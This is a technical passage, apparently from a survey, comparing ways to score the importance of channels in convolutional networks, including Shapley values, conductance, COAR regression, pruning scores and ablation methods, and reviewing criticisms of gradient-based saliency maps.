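Integrated Gradients from zero also gives E and F 2.5 each, but its results differ from the Shapley values when the activations are unequal. With $E=3$ and $F=1$, Integrated Gradients gives 3.75 and 1.25. The Shapley values stay at 2.5 each, because either channel alone is still enough.

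The idea of treating a system's parts as players in a game predates its use on image classifiers. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* applies it to experiments that disable several genes or neurons at once. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied it to all 17,216 filters before the logit layer of Inception-v3, using ImageNet accuracy as $V$. They removed a filter by fixing its output at its mean over validation images. They scored the filters from all layers together because scoring each layer separately misses interactions between layers.

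Trying every order of 17,216 filters is infeasible, so the method samples random orders. For each order, it removes filters one by one and records the change in accuracy. When accuracy falls below a threshold, it stops and records a contribution of zero for the remaining filters. It also stops sampling filters that are clearly inside or outside the top 100. On a smaller network, SqueezeNet, dropping these filters early used 8.7% of the samples that ordinary sampling needed, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.988 with the one from ordinary sampling.

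Removing about 10% of Inception-v3's filters at random is enough to ruin the network. So although the formula averages over networks of every size, nearly all of a filter's value comes from networks that still have about 90% of their filters.

Removing the top 10 filters in the ranking lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, and removing the top 30 reduced it to chance. Removing 20 filters chosen at random didn't change accuracy. Ghorbani and Zou also computed values for four individual classes, including zebra and dumbbell, and found that their ranking identified critical filters more effectively than single ablation did.

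Ranking by conductance took about twice as many removals as ranking by Shapley values to reduce Inception-v3 to chance accuracy. That comparison favours Shapley values because they average the same quantity that the test measures. Ghorbani and Zou also computed conductance from only 100 images, while their own method drew batches of 128 from a pool of 25,000. In a fairer test on the class "carousel", both methods used 25 images. Removing the top 20 filters left 8% accuracy when Shapley values ranked them and 40% when conductance did. The test set had only 25 images, so these figures correspond to two and ten correct answers.

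The sign of a Shapley value is useful too. Ghorbani and Zou measured how much each filter in a SqueezeNet that classified faces by gender contributed to accuracy on a balanced set of faces. Removing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy on Black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%. A ranking by absolute value would have mixed these filters with the ones that contributed most to accuracy.

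The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Ranking the filters of Inception-v3 took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. Ghorbani and Zou report about 45 million forward passes, but their figures of 3,000 orders and fewer than 1,500 removals per order imply at most 4.5 million passes, each on a batch of 128 images. They describe conductance as requiring about as much computation, at 19 hours, but they computed it separately for each filter. With 100 images and 50 steps, the simplified formula from Shrikumar and colleagues would take 5,000 backward passes for all the filters together.

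### What a Shapley value still hides

A Shapley value of 2.5 doesn't show whether a channel is redundant. Here are three ways in which E and F, both with an activation of 1, could supply the same 5 points:

| Term in the logit | Gradient of each | Loss from removing one | Loss from removing both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5\min(E+F,1)$ | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| $2.5(E+F)$ | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
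| $5\max(E+F-1,0)$ | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |

Either channel alone produces the full effect in the first row, the two channels' effects add up in the second, and both channels are needed in the third. The Shapley values are the same in all three rows, but removing one channel eliminates none of the effect in the first, part of it in the second, and all of it in the third.

Redundancy also lowers the Shapley values of individual channels. If any one of ten channels could supply the 5 points, each would get 0.5 and could rank below a channel with a small effect of its own. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* compares this to an orchestra's string section, which has a large value as a whole even though each player has a small one, because the others can cover for a missing player.

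Ghorbani and Zou saw something similar when they trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout, which randomly disables filters during training. Its Shapley values were closer to zero, and its performance fell less when its highest-ranked filters were removed. They suggest that dropout had made the filters more redundant, but removing the top 30 still destroyed the network's performance.

Removing a second part can undo the damage from removing the first. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) reports such a case in a small non-convolutional network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. One of its output units stood for "no action". An input connection excited this unit, and a connection from the unit to itself inhibited it. Cutting only the self-connection made the network freeze, cutting only the input connection did no harm, and cutting both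 restored normal play.

If normal play scores 1 and freezing scores 0, the Shapley values in this two-part version are 0.5 for the self-connection and −0.5 for the input connection. Fakhar and Hilgetag found the same signs in the full network. The negative value shows that the input connection can do harm, which removing that connection alone does not show. But the values don't show that the self-connection matters only because of the input connection. Fakhar and Hilgetag had to measure how the two interact to find that out.

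For E and F, the interaction is

$$I_{EF}=V(\{E,F\})-V(\{E\})-V(\{F\})+V(\varnothing).$$

In the table, the interaction is −5 when either channel is enough, 0 when their effects add up, and 5 when the network needs both. Researchers have proposed several ways to extend this to larger networks. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) averages the interaction over random orders. *Explanation of Machine Learning Models of Colon Cancer Using SHAP* (2022) relates the result to ordinary Shapley values, each of which equals the channel's own effect plus half of its interactions. For each channel in the redundant pair, that is $5+\frac12(-5)=2.5$.

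These indices don't all divide the output the same way. The Shapley–Taylor index gives the redundant pair individual effects of 5 and 5 and an interaction of −5, which add up to the output of 5. An older index keeps the ordinary Shapley values of 2.5 and 2.5 with the same interaction, so its terms add up to 0. *Faith-Shap* (2022) explains that the older index drops the requirement that the terms add up to the output.

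Measuring interactions becomes impractical as the number of channels grows. The filters of Inception-v3 form about 148 million pairs, and testing every pair could still miss redundancy in larger groups. For example, if any one of three channels is enough to maintain the output, removing any two of them leaves it unchanged.

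## Tests of channel scores against ablation and pruning

The obvious test of a channel score is to remove channels and check whether removing those with high scores damages the network most. Ghorbani and Zou did this with Shapley values, and other researchers have tested scores that take far less computation. The results depend heavily on the design of the experiment. For example, a score can perfectly predict the effect of removing one channel but poorly predict the effect of removing a thousand together.

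### Removing one filter at a time

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four scores on GoogLeNet, using 100 ImageNet validation images and 5,484 filters. The scores were activation, gradient times activation, conductance and internal influence.

For each score and each image, they took the ten filters with the highest scores and removed them one at a time by setting the filter's bias to minus infinity, so that its ReLU always outputs zero. They recorded how far the logit of the predicted class dropped and computed the Pearson correlation between the scores and the drops, which is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. They made a similar comparison using 100 inputs to a smaller convolutional network, which has 256 filters and classifies the sentiment of reviews.

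| Score | Correlation in GoogLeNet | Correlation in the text network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Gradient times activation came first in both networks, but Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that removing filters one at a time favours it. Single ablation moves one filter's activations to zero while the other filters in the layer keep their actual values. Gradient times activation also holds the other filters fixed, but uses the slope at the start of that path instead of the average slope along it. Conductance follows a path on which all the filters change together. For the redundant channels E and F, single ablation and gradient times activation both give 0, while conductance gives each channel 2.5 if the two rise together from zero. The test would count conductance's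 score as an error, even though removing both channels lowers the logit by 5.

The test is a fair way to judge low-compute estimates of the effect of removing one filter, but its results, 0.92 against 0.79, don't show which score is better for dividing the logit among all the filters.

The 0.99 in the text network is even less surprising. Only a pooling step and a layer of ten units separate its filters from the logit, so there are few places where the slope can change.

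Dhamdhere and colleagues' selection of filters in GoogLeNet also limits the test. For each image and score, they removed only the top ten filters by that score and left the other 5,474 in place. The four correlations therefore describe different sets of filters, and the experiment can reveal filters that score too high but not filters that score too low. A saturated filter, like channel C in the four-channel example, gets zero from gradient times activation and never makes the top ten. The correlation could be 0.92 even if there were many such filters.

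Dhamdhere and colleagues didn't test the gradient-magnitude score. Of the four scores, internal influence is the most similar to it, because it also leaves out the activation. But it averages gradients along a path and lets positive and negative ones cancel, while the gradient-magnitude score uses only the actual image and adds up absolute values. The figure of 0.487 therefore can't replace the missing result, though it suggests that a gradient without the activation can predict the effect of ablation poorly, even after averaging along a path has dealt with saturation.

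The missing factors did more harm in the text network. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute the negative correlation to the embedding, the list of numbers that represents each word. The embedding's values are mostly negative in this network, and conductance multiplies by them but internal influence doesn't.

Dhamdhere and colleagues also removed filters cumulatively until GoogLeNet changed its prediction. When they removed filters in order of conductance, the prediction changed after 3.7 filters on average. Only 3 of the 100 images required removing more than 10 filters, and none required more than 16. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only 5 images, so the choice of filters matters. Because this experiment removes several filters together, it gives gradient times activation less of an advantage. However, they report no such counts for gradient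 times activation, so it can't be compared with conductance on this test.

Their last experiment on GoogLeNet used the scores to choose features for a new classifier. They made four sets of five ImageNet classes: one of dog breeds, one of water vessels and two chosen at random. With about 30 training images per class, they picked the filters with the highest total score for any class and trained a linear classifier on those filters alone. With five filters, average accuracy over the four sets was 68.9% for conductance, 56.9% for gradient times activation, 48.5% for internal influence and 46.5% for activation. Guessing would give 20%. With twenty filters, conductance reached 87.8% and gradient times activation 84.4%, while the other two reached 72.5% and 60.5%.

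Conductance didn't score highest in every comparison. On the water vessels with 15 filters, internal influence reached 71.95% and conductance 70.73%, but with roughly 20 test images per class the difference is about one image. A more serious limitation is that the new classifier learns its own weights, so a filter can distinguish a meerkat from a cheeseburger very well even if GoogLeNet hardly uses it to do so. The accuracies therefore measure how much information the chosen filters carry about the classes, which is related to influence but not identical to it.

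### Removing a thousand filters at once

In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) removed many random sets of filters and looked for the scores that best predicted the results, rather than starting with a formula for the scores. They call the method COAR, for component attribution via regression.

One of their networks was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with 22,720 filters. Their output $f$ was the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. For each image, the method works as follows:

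1. Choose 5% of the filters at random, which is 1,136 filters, and set their weights to zero.
2. Run the image through the damaged network and record the margin.
3. Repeat this for 100,000 random sets.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from the list of filters that are still intact.

If $S$ is the set of removed filters, the fitted model is

$$f(S)\approx b+\sum_{k\notin S}w_k,$$

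and $w_k$ is the score of filter $k$. It estimates how much the margin falls, on average, when that filter is missing along with a random selection of others.

To test the scores, Shah and colleagues removed new random sets of filters of the same size and correlated the predicted margins with the actual ones. The correlation averaged 0.65 across images. The best of the four alternatives was leave-one-out, which removes each filter separately and adds up the effects, with a correlation of 0.34.

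Gradient times parameter, a relative of gradient times activation, is the most relevant alternative here. It multiplies the gradient with respect to a filter's weights by the change in those weights to give a first-order estimate of the leave-one-out effect. Shah and colleagues plot its results without giving the numbers, but since leave-one-out was the best alternative, the correlation for gradient times parameter can't have exceeded 0.34 in this setting. Conductance and internal influence had low correlations in all three networks in the main comparison.

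This result is worse for gradient scores than the first experiment's, because a better approximation to single ablation wouldn't solve the problem. Even a gradient score that matched single ablation exactly would reach only 0.34. Once 1,136 filters are missing, each remaining filter operates in a changed network, where its effect can differ greatly from its effect in the intact one.

Channels E and F show what the regression does about this. Together they add 5 points unless both are missing. Suppose each goes missing independently with probability $p$. Removing E costs 5 points if F is also missing and nothing otherwise, so the regression gives E a score of

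$$w_E=5p.$$

The filter's COAR score is 0.25 if 5% of the filters are missing and 0.5 if 10% are, while its leave-one-out score is 0 and its Shapley value is 2.5. A COAR score can therefore be interpreted only if the share of missing filters is stated. In ResNet-50, Shah and colleagues found that scores fitted with 5% of the filters missing better predicted the effects of small removals, and scores fitted with 10% missing better predicted the effects of large ones.

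Their main test therefore favours COAR, which was fitted to removals of exactly the kind it then had to predict. But COAR beat every alternative at every share of removed filters they tried. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, COAR scores fitted with 10% of the filters removed had a correlation of 0.74 at that share, 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%.

The square of a 0.65 correlation is about 0.42, so the sum of the scores accounts for less than half of the variation in the margin. Some of the rest must come from interactions between filters, which no sum of fixed scores can capture. Some may be estimation error, since the regression fits 22,720 scores for every image from 100,000 noisy observations.

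COAR takes much more computation than a gradient, but not necessarily more than leave-one-out. In ResNet-50, COAR still did better than leave-one-out when it used only a fifth of the data, or 20,000 damaged networks, while leave-one-out needs 22,720.

Shah and colleagues then used the scores to edit networks. They compared each filter's scores on a few target images with its scores on reference images, and removed the filters with the largest differences. Removing 8 of ResNet-50's filters lowered accuracy on the class "chain-link fence" from 66% to 20% and preserved overall accuracy. They also edited a version of ResNet-50 that identifies blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Its accuracy was 47% on the group it handled worst, blond men. Removing 26 filters raised this to 85% but lowered overall test accuracy by 5%. As in Ghorbani and Zou's experiment on faces, finding these harmful filters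 required signed scores.

### What pruning experiments measure

Most evidence about channel scores comes from people who want smaller networks. The most informative pruning experiments measure the effect of removing each channel before any retraining. In their 2016 paper, Molchanov and colleagues ranked feature maps by the absolute change in loss when they removed each one, then compared this ranking with those from several scores. They used Spearman's rank correlation,

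$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)},$$

where $N$ is the number of feature maps and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of map $i$. It is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

They tested VGG-16 and AlexNet on photographs of birds and flowers, and AlexNet on ImageNet too. Of all the scores, their version of gradient times activation correlated best with the correct ranking, within layers and, after scaling by layer, across them. The other scores included the size of the weights, statistics of the activations and Optimal Brain Damage, but not the plain gradient. The test has the same bias as the single-filter test on GoogLeNet, because gradient times activation approximates the quantity that defines the correct ranking.

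In a 2019 paper by Molchanov and colleagues, the correct ranking depended little on the images used to compute it. They measured the effects of removal separately on training and test images, and the two sets of effects had a correlation of 95.67%. Switching to the test images changed the entries in their comparison by only 0.04 on average and did not change the order of the methods.

Persand and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 396 scores built from the four-part scheme described earlier. They pruned five networks trained on CIFAR-10, always removing the channel with the lowest score in the whole network, once without retraining and once with retraining whenever accuracy on the training images fell too far. The table gives the largest share of convolutional weights they could remove before test accuracy fell by more than 1%, with the retraining results in the first three columns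 of results.

| Network | Best score from weights alone | Best score from activations alone | Best score using gradients | Best score without retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 76.7% | 69.9% | 88.1% | 20.0% |
| CIFAR10 (a small network) | 34.6% | 38.0% | 39.5% | 22.3% |
| NIN | 37.6% | 28.0% | 51.7% | 27.1% |
| AlexNet | 85.9% | 79.5% | 90.8% | 65.4% |
| SqueezeNet | 90.9% | 91.5% | 94.6% | 69.3% |

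Scores that use gradients ranked first in every network. However, most of the metrics in the scheme involve derivatives, and the best of many scores tends to beat the best of a few. More importantly, the best score in every network multiplied first or second derivatives by the weights or activations, rather than using the gradient alone. The gradient-magnitude score fits the scheme, but Persand and colleagues report no separate result for it.

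Liu and Wu (2018), in *Channel Pruning Based on Mean Gradient for Accelerating Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested their mean-gradient score separately. Later papers disagree on whether this score can be negative, but the original formula takes the absolute value after averaging over positions. Liu and Wu distinguish their feature maps from the outputs of the ReLU, so they seem to take the gradient before the ReLU. If so, a channel that outputs zero at every position after the ReLU also scores zero, which avoids one of the worst failures of the gradient-magnitude score.

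One test of the gradient ranking was to remove channels from four layers of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, without retraining. In each layer, channels were removed in one of three orders: largest mean gradient first, smallest first, or random. Accuracy dropped quickly when the channels with the largest mean gradients were removed first. When those with the smallest were removed first, accuracy stayed higher than with random removal until about 40% of the layer had been removed. Random removal already did serious damage at about 20%.

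This is better evidence than the early test on faces, because the network is much larger and Liu and Wu also test random removal. It shows that a score that isn't multiplied by the activation can still help identify which channels a network needs. But they didn't compare the mean gradient with other scores in this test, so it may do no better here than a simple average of the activations. They later compared it with activations and weights, but only in networks they retrained after every round of pruning.

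### Why retraining hides influence

Accuracy after retraining is weak evidence about influence because the network that someone measures at the end isn't the one whose channels they ranked. Let $L(\theta)$ be the loss of a network with weights $\theta$, and let $L_{-k}$ be the loss with channel $k$ removed. The ablation effect on the loss is

$$L_{-k}(\theta)-L(\theta),$$

whereas a pruning experiment with retraining measures something closer to

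$$\min_{\theta'}L_{-k}(\theta')-L(\theta).$$

The second quantity measures how well retraining the remaining channels can make up for the loss of channel $k$. Suppose two channels always have the same activation, $a_1=a_2$, and the logit is $5a_1+0a_2$. Only the first channel influences the logit, and removing it sets the logit to 0. But a little retraining can change the second weight from 0 to 5, which makes the network work exactly as before. Someone who looked only at the final accuracy would wrongly conclude that the first channel hadn't mattered.

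Persand and colleagues could remove 20.0% of the convolutional weights in LeNet-5 without retraining and 88.1% with it, as the last column of their table shows. They also found that scores that all removed about 90% to 95% of the weights with retraining needed very different amounts of it. The scores that had done well without retraining needed less, so retraining had obscured real differences between the rankings.

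Sometimes a pruned network does better than the original. Liu and Wu's method removed 34% of the channels of VGG-16, which saved 70.3% of the arithmetic, and after retraining the error fell from 7.53% to 7.49%. This doesn't show that the removed channels were harmful, because the improvement could reflect the extra training as much as the choice of channels.

In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied recovery more directly, though for individual weights rather than channels. They removed weights from different size bands and retrained the rest. Without the largest 10% of the weights, accuracy stayed 10% to 20% below its original level after retraining. But when they divided this group into narrower bands, the networks recovered almost completely from the loss of every band except the one around the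 largest 0.1%.

Recovery is thus a different property from the immediate effect of a change. Chen and colleagues report it separately from two other measures, one of which is the overlap between the largest weights and the weights whose removal most affects accuracy. For the top 10% of each ranking, that overlap was at most about 25%, compared with the roughly 10% expected from two unrelated rankings. Chen and colleagues didn't rank anything by gradient.

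Some researchers now leave out retraining for this reason. Persand, Anderson and Gregg (2022), in *Domino Saliency Metrics*, omit it so that it doesn't obscure the score's contribution. They prune until test accuracy has fallen by 5% and count the weights removed.

Their experiments also show a problem that remains without retraining. Deleting one channel of the running sum in a residual network requires deleting the matching filter in every block that feeds it. Most pruning programs still score these filters individually, so in practice the whole group is removed when its lowest-scoring filter is selected. Persand and colleagues instead combine the scores within each group. In AlexNet, which has a similar constraint because it splits some of its convolutions into groups, this let them remove up to 25% more of the weights on CIFAR-10. In ResNet-50 the gain was a few percentage points. In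 some networks, a score that uses only the size of the weights could match gradient-based scores after this change. A pruning result can therefore depend as much on how the program groups the channels as on which score it uses.

### What takes the place of a missing channel

Even without retraining, experimenters can remove a channel in several ways, because the next layer still needs input values in its place. They commonly replace the channel's activations with zero, with the channel's mean over a dataset, or with its activations on a randomly chosen image, which is called resampling.

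The choice of ablation can reverse a ranking. Suppose two channels in the last layer each have one position and an outgoing weight of 1. Channel G is 9 on half of the images and 11 on the other half, while channel H is 0 on half and 4 on the other half. The table gives the average squared change in the logit under each kind of ablation.

| Channel | Zero | Mean | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| G (9 or 11) | 101 | 1 | 2 |
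| H (0 or 4) | 8 | 4 | 8 |

Zero ablation ranks channel G first by a wide margin, but most of G's effect is a constant that a bias could replace. The other two methods measure only how much a channel varies between images, and they rank channel H first.

Mean ablation can also mislead. Suppose that $H$ instead feeds the function $H-2\max(H-2,0)$. This function is 0 at both values that $H$ takes on real images, 0 and 4, so the channel never changes the output on those images. Mean ablation sets $H$ to 2, a value that never occurs, and the function then equals 2. It therefore measures an effect that the channel never has. Resampling avoids this mistake, but it can produce impossible combinations of channel activations, such as those for a dog's ear in the middle of a picture of a car.

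Shah and colleagues make the same general point in a remark titled "Ablation is not removal". Setting weights or activations to zero makes later activations unlike any that occurred in training, and a component score predicts the network's response to that disturbance.

Their own procedure has a further complication. Because of the batch normalisation in a ResNet, with its fixed mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a filter whose weights are all zero still produces the value

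$$\beta-\frac{\gamma\mu}{\sigma}$$

at every position, before any ReLU. This is generally neither zero nor the channel's usual mean, which is about $\beta$ at that point. The paper on Domino metrics warns about such leftover constants, and pruning programs usually set the shift to zero as well. The leave-one-out scores in Shah and colleagues' comparison may therefore rank filters differently from an experiment that sets the same channels' activations to zero.

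Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, try to find the least arbitrary replacement for an ablated component's value. They divide the damage from an ablation into deletion, the loss of the information the component carried about the input, and what they call spoofing, in which the replacement value inserts false information. That value may make the network treat the image like a different image, or combine with the other activations into something the network has never processed. Only the damage from deletion indicates how much the network needs the component.

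To keep spoofing as low as possible, they replace the component with the constant that does the least damage on average:

$$\Delta_k=\min_r\;\mathbb E_x\Big[L\big(M(x\text{ with }a_k=r),\,M(x)\big)\Big],$$

where $M(x)$ is the original network's output and $L$ measures how far the damaged network's output departs from it. No replacement that ignores the input can do better. Zero and the mean are just two possible values of $r$. Resampling picks $r$ at random, so its expected damage is an average over many values, and an average can't be lower than the minimum. All these methods delete the same information, so any damage beyond $\Delta_k$ must come from spoofing.

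For channels G and H in the first example, the best constant is the mean, because the output is linear and the measure is the squared change. When H feeds the function that is zero at both 0 and 4, either value works best, and the damage is zero, as it should be.

Li and Janson tested optimal ablation on GPT-2 small, a language model, using sentences in which the model has to supply the right name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. If their reasoning is right, most of the damage from the usual methods was due to spoofing. They also compared each method with a more careful intervention, which replaces a component's value with the one it takes on the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation with this intervention was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean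 ablation and for resampling, and 0.590 for zero ablation.

These components were attention heads and larger blocks of a language model, so the percentages may not carry over to channels. Zero is a more natural value for a channel after a ReLU, which often outputs zero. The principle does carry over and is easy to apply to pruning, since a program can fold the best constant into the next layer's biases before deleting the channel. Finding the constant is more work, because each channel needs a separate optimisation. Using the best constant also doesn't account for redundancy, so removing E alone still does no harm, whatever value replaces it.

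The nearest evidence for convolutional networks comes from Shah and colleagues, who repeated their experiment on ResNet-18 but halved the filters' activations instead of setting them to zero. Halving disturbs the network less, and the correlation between predicted and actual margins stayed above 0.75 for most shares of filters between 1% and 40%. Scores fitted to the halved activations also predicted the effects of setting filters to zero, which suggests that the scores don't depend heavily on the size of the disturbance. But both interventions shrink the activations towards zero, so their agreement doesn't show whether replacing activations with their mean, or with the best constant, would rank the filters in the same order.

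## Failures of gradient saliency maps and which of them apply to channels

Most published criticism of gradients concerns saliency maps, which score the pixels of an image, rather than channels. To apply it to channels, one can cut the network at a hidden layer and treat everything before the cut as preprocessing, as *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* does (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022). The activations at the cut then become the inputs of a smaller network, so whatever is true of inputs in general is true of them. But channels, unlike pixels, have no fixed units and no fixed correspondence from one network to another, and several of the criticisms depend on these differences.

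The cut also allows fairer comparisons. Researchers usually apply Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer and other gradient methods at the pixels. When Rao and colleagues compared methods at the same layer, the apparent differences between some of them disappeared.

### Random weights

Replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers ought to change an explanation of its predictions. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built two tests on this idea. In the first, they randomised the weights, either cumulatively from the output layer down to the input or in one layer at a time, and compared each new map with the original. In the second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They used Inception v3 on ImageNet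 and smaller networks on pictures of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion MNIST).

The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed, however much of the network was random. It computes a gradient but also discards negative values each time it passes back through a ReLU. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's maps by Grad-CAM's, also failed.

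In maps of a bird made with gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of Inception were given random weights, and the absolute scores kept much of their order. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues explain that multiplying a fixed image by random numbers preserves much of the image's structure. A person could easily mistake such a map for an explanation. An edge detector, which uses no network, also produces convincing maps.

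Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images had decided the outcome. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so even a random network's map may correctly highlight the digit. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network should use different parts of the image from a random one. For example, they joined two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one determine the label. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on these pairs to about 77% accuracy. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation then highlighted the photograph that determined the label, while a random network's maps covered both photographs.

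Yona and Greenfeld's evidence is a set of example maps, but it is enough to show that guided backpropagation can respond to the weights. They accept that an explanation must depend on the network, but conclude that this requirement may be too weak to distinguish between the existing methods.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports a more serious problem. Binder and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 ImageNet images with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation did clearly better in this test than gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, although it had done worse than all three in the weight-randomization check.

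One reason is noise. A common measure of how similar two maps are, the structural similarity index, multiplies two factors for each pair of patches $A$ and $B$. One of them is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C$ is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have zero covariance, so the factor is close to zero and the maps count as very different. Pure noise therefore gets an excellent result. Since gradients in deep networks resemble noise, they may owe part of their success to it.

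The other reason is that a network with random upper layers has much in common with the original. In a ResNet-34, randomising one layer left the 1,000 logits strongly correlated with their former values, because the residual connection carried most of the signal past that layer. A faithful explanation should then change little. Binder and colleagues conclude that the check can show whether an explanation responds to the weights at all, but can't rank the methods that pass. They concede that their own comparison is imperfect too, because covering parts of an image creates unnatural inputs.

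The basic finding has held up. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that all the tested methods that leave backpropagation unmodified are sensitive to randomising the weights. Researchers still use the check, but sometimes infer too much from it. Low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation shows only that the maps depend on the weights, yet *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes the low similarity it finds to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

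For channels, the result of the randomisation test depends on which weights are randomised. In the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, the gradient-magnitude score is $|w_k|$, the size of the classifier's weight for that channel. Randomising the classifier gives a random ranking, so the score passes. Randomising the layers below doesn't change $w_k$, so the ranking would stay the same even if every filter were random and the channels detected nothing useful. The good result for pixel gradients therefore doesn't apply to this layer.

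The label-shuffling test can't be applied to channels in its original form, because it compares two separately trained networks. Their input pixels correspond, but channel 17 of one network has no particular relation to channel 17 of the other, so a difference between their channel rankings would be meaningless.

Even where the test works, it can favour the wrong score. Suppose two channels feed a linear classifier and one is $K$ times as active as the other. If both weights are random draws from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the probability that the weaker channel makes the larger contribution is

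$$P\big(|w_Sa_S|\ge|w_La_L|\big)=1-\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan K,$$

where $S$ marks the weaker channel and $L$ the stronger. This is a simple case of a result that Binder and colleagues prove for sets of activations. For $K=10$, the probability is about 6%. Gradient times activation would therefore usually keep the strongly active channel on top after randomisation, whereas a ranking by gradient would reverse the two half of the time. By the logic of the check, the gradient looks better because it changes more. But the active channel really does contribute more to the randomised network, so a good measure of contribution should keep it on top.

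### Shifted inputs

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) added a constant to the input in a way that left the network's predictions unchanged. Plain gradients stayed the same, but many other methods, including gradient times input, gave different attributions. They propose that a saliency method should respond to such a transformation only if the network does, and call this requirement input invariance.

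Gradient times input changes, as in the earlier example with a shifted channel, because the product depends on where zero is. Integrated Gradients also changes if the baseline is zero, but it stays the same if the baseline is a black image, because the black image shifts along with the input. A defender of these methods can therefore reply that the problem is treating the number zero as the absence of a feature.

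As with inputs, shifting a channel's activations changes gradient times activation but not the plain gradient. This is not a reason to prefer the gradient, because rescaling a channel reorders the gradient ranking and leaves gradient times activation unchanged. A fair test of input invariance for channels therefore has to include both shifts and rescaling. Conductance passes this test, as does gradient times activation when the activation is measured from the channel's mean.

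Zero ablation also measures different effects in the two versions of the network, because setting a shifted channel to zero is equivalent to setting the original channel to $-d$, where $d$ is the size of the shift. Mean ablation gives the same result in both.

### Small changes to the image or the network

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2019), altered the image, which the studies above kept fixed. They searched for changes that a person would hardly notice and that left the predicted class the same but produced a very different saliency map. Dombrowski and colleagues manipulated maps in a similar way. Zhang and McMillan, in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), treat this vulnerability as established.

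Part of the reply is that these failures come partly from the network. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) distinguishes between networks whose predictions stay the same under small changes to the input and networks whose attributions do. According to the paper, the two properties are linked by a limit on how fast the output can change, and some training methods that stabilize the predictions also stabilize the attributions.

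The same fragility affects channels wherever later ReLUs can switch on or off. Suppose two channels, each with one position, produce the logit

$$y=2a_1+3a_2+10\max(0,\,a_1-a_2).$$

A tiny increase in $a_1$ carries the last term past its threshold:

| | $a_1=0.999,\ a_2=1$ | $a_1=1.001,\ a_2=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 4.998 | 5.012 |
| Gradients | 2, 3 | 12, −7 |
| Gradient times activation | 2.0, 3.0 | 12.0, −7.0 |
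| Ablation effects (set to zero) | 2.0, −7.0 | 2.0, −7.0 |

The logit barely moves, but channel 1 now ranks first instead of channel 2, whether the ranking uses the size of the gradient or gradient times activation. The ablation effects hardly change because they are differences between outputs, and the output changes continuously. If the logit changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the activations, a change of size $\delta$ can alter an ablation effect by at most $2L\delta$. There is no such limit for the gradient of a ReLU network. An attacker can still manipulate ablation effects by choosing pixel changes that move the activations a long way.

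How easily an attacker can change a ranking by altering images depends on the layer and the number of images. In the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, the gradient-magnitude score doesn't depend on the image, so altering the image can't change it. In earlier layers, averaging the score over many images helps, because altering only a few of them would usually have little effect on the average.

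Heo, Joo and Moon altered the network instead. According to Lerma and Lucas, fine-tuning a trained network with an extra loss term that depended on the saliency maps made the maps misleading while accuracy held up. The same training could target a channel score. But retraining changes the weights, so the new channel ranking might correctly describe the retrained network. Only removing channels would show whether it does.

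### One function added to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that a network's logit gradients can be almost anything without affecting its predictions. Their argument concerns pixels, but it works in the same way for the activations $a$ of any layer. Choose any function $g(a)$ and add it to the logit of every class, so that $\tilde y_c=y_c+g$. The new probabilities are

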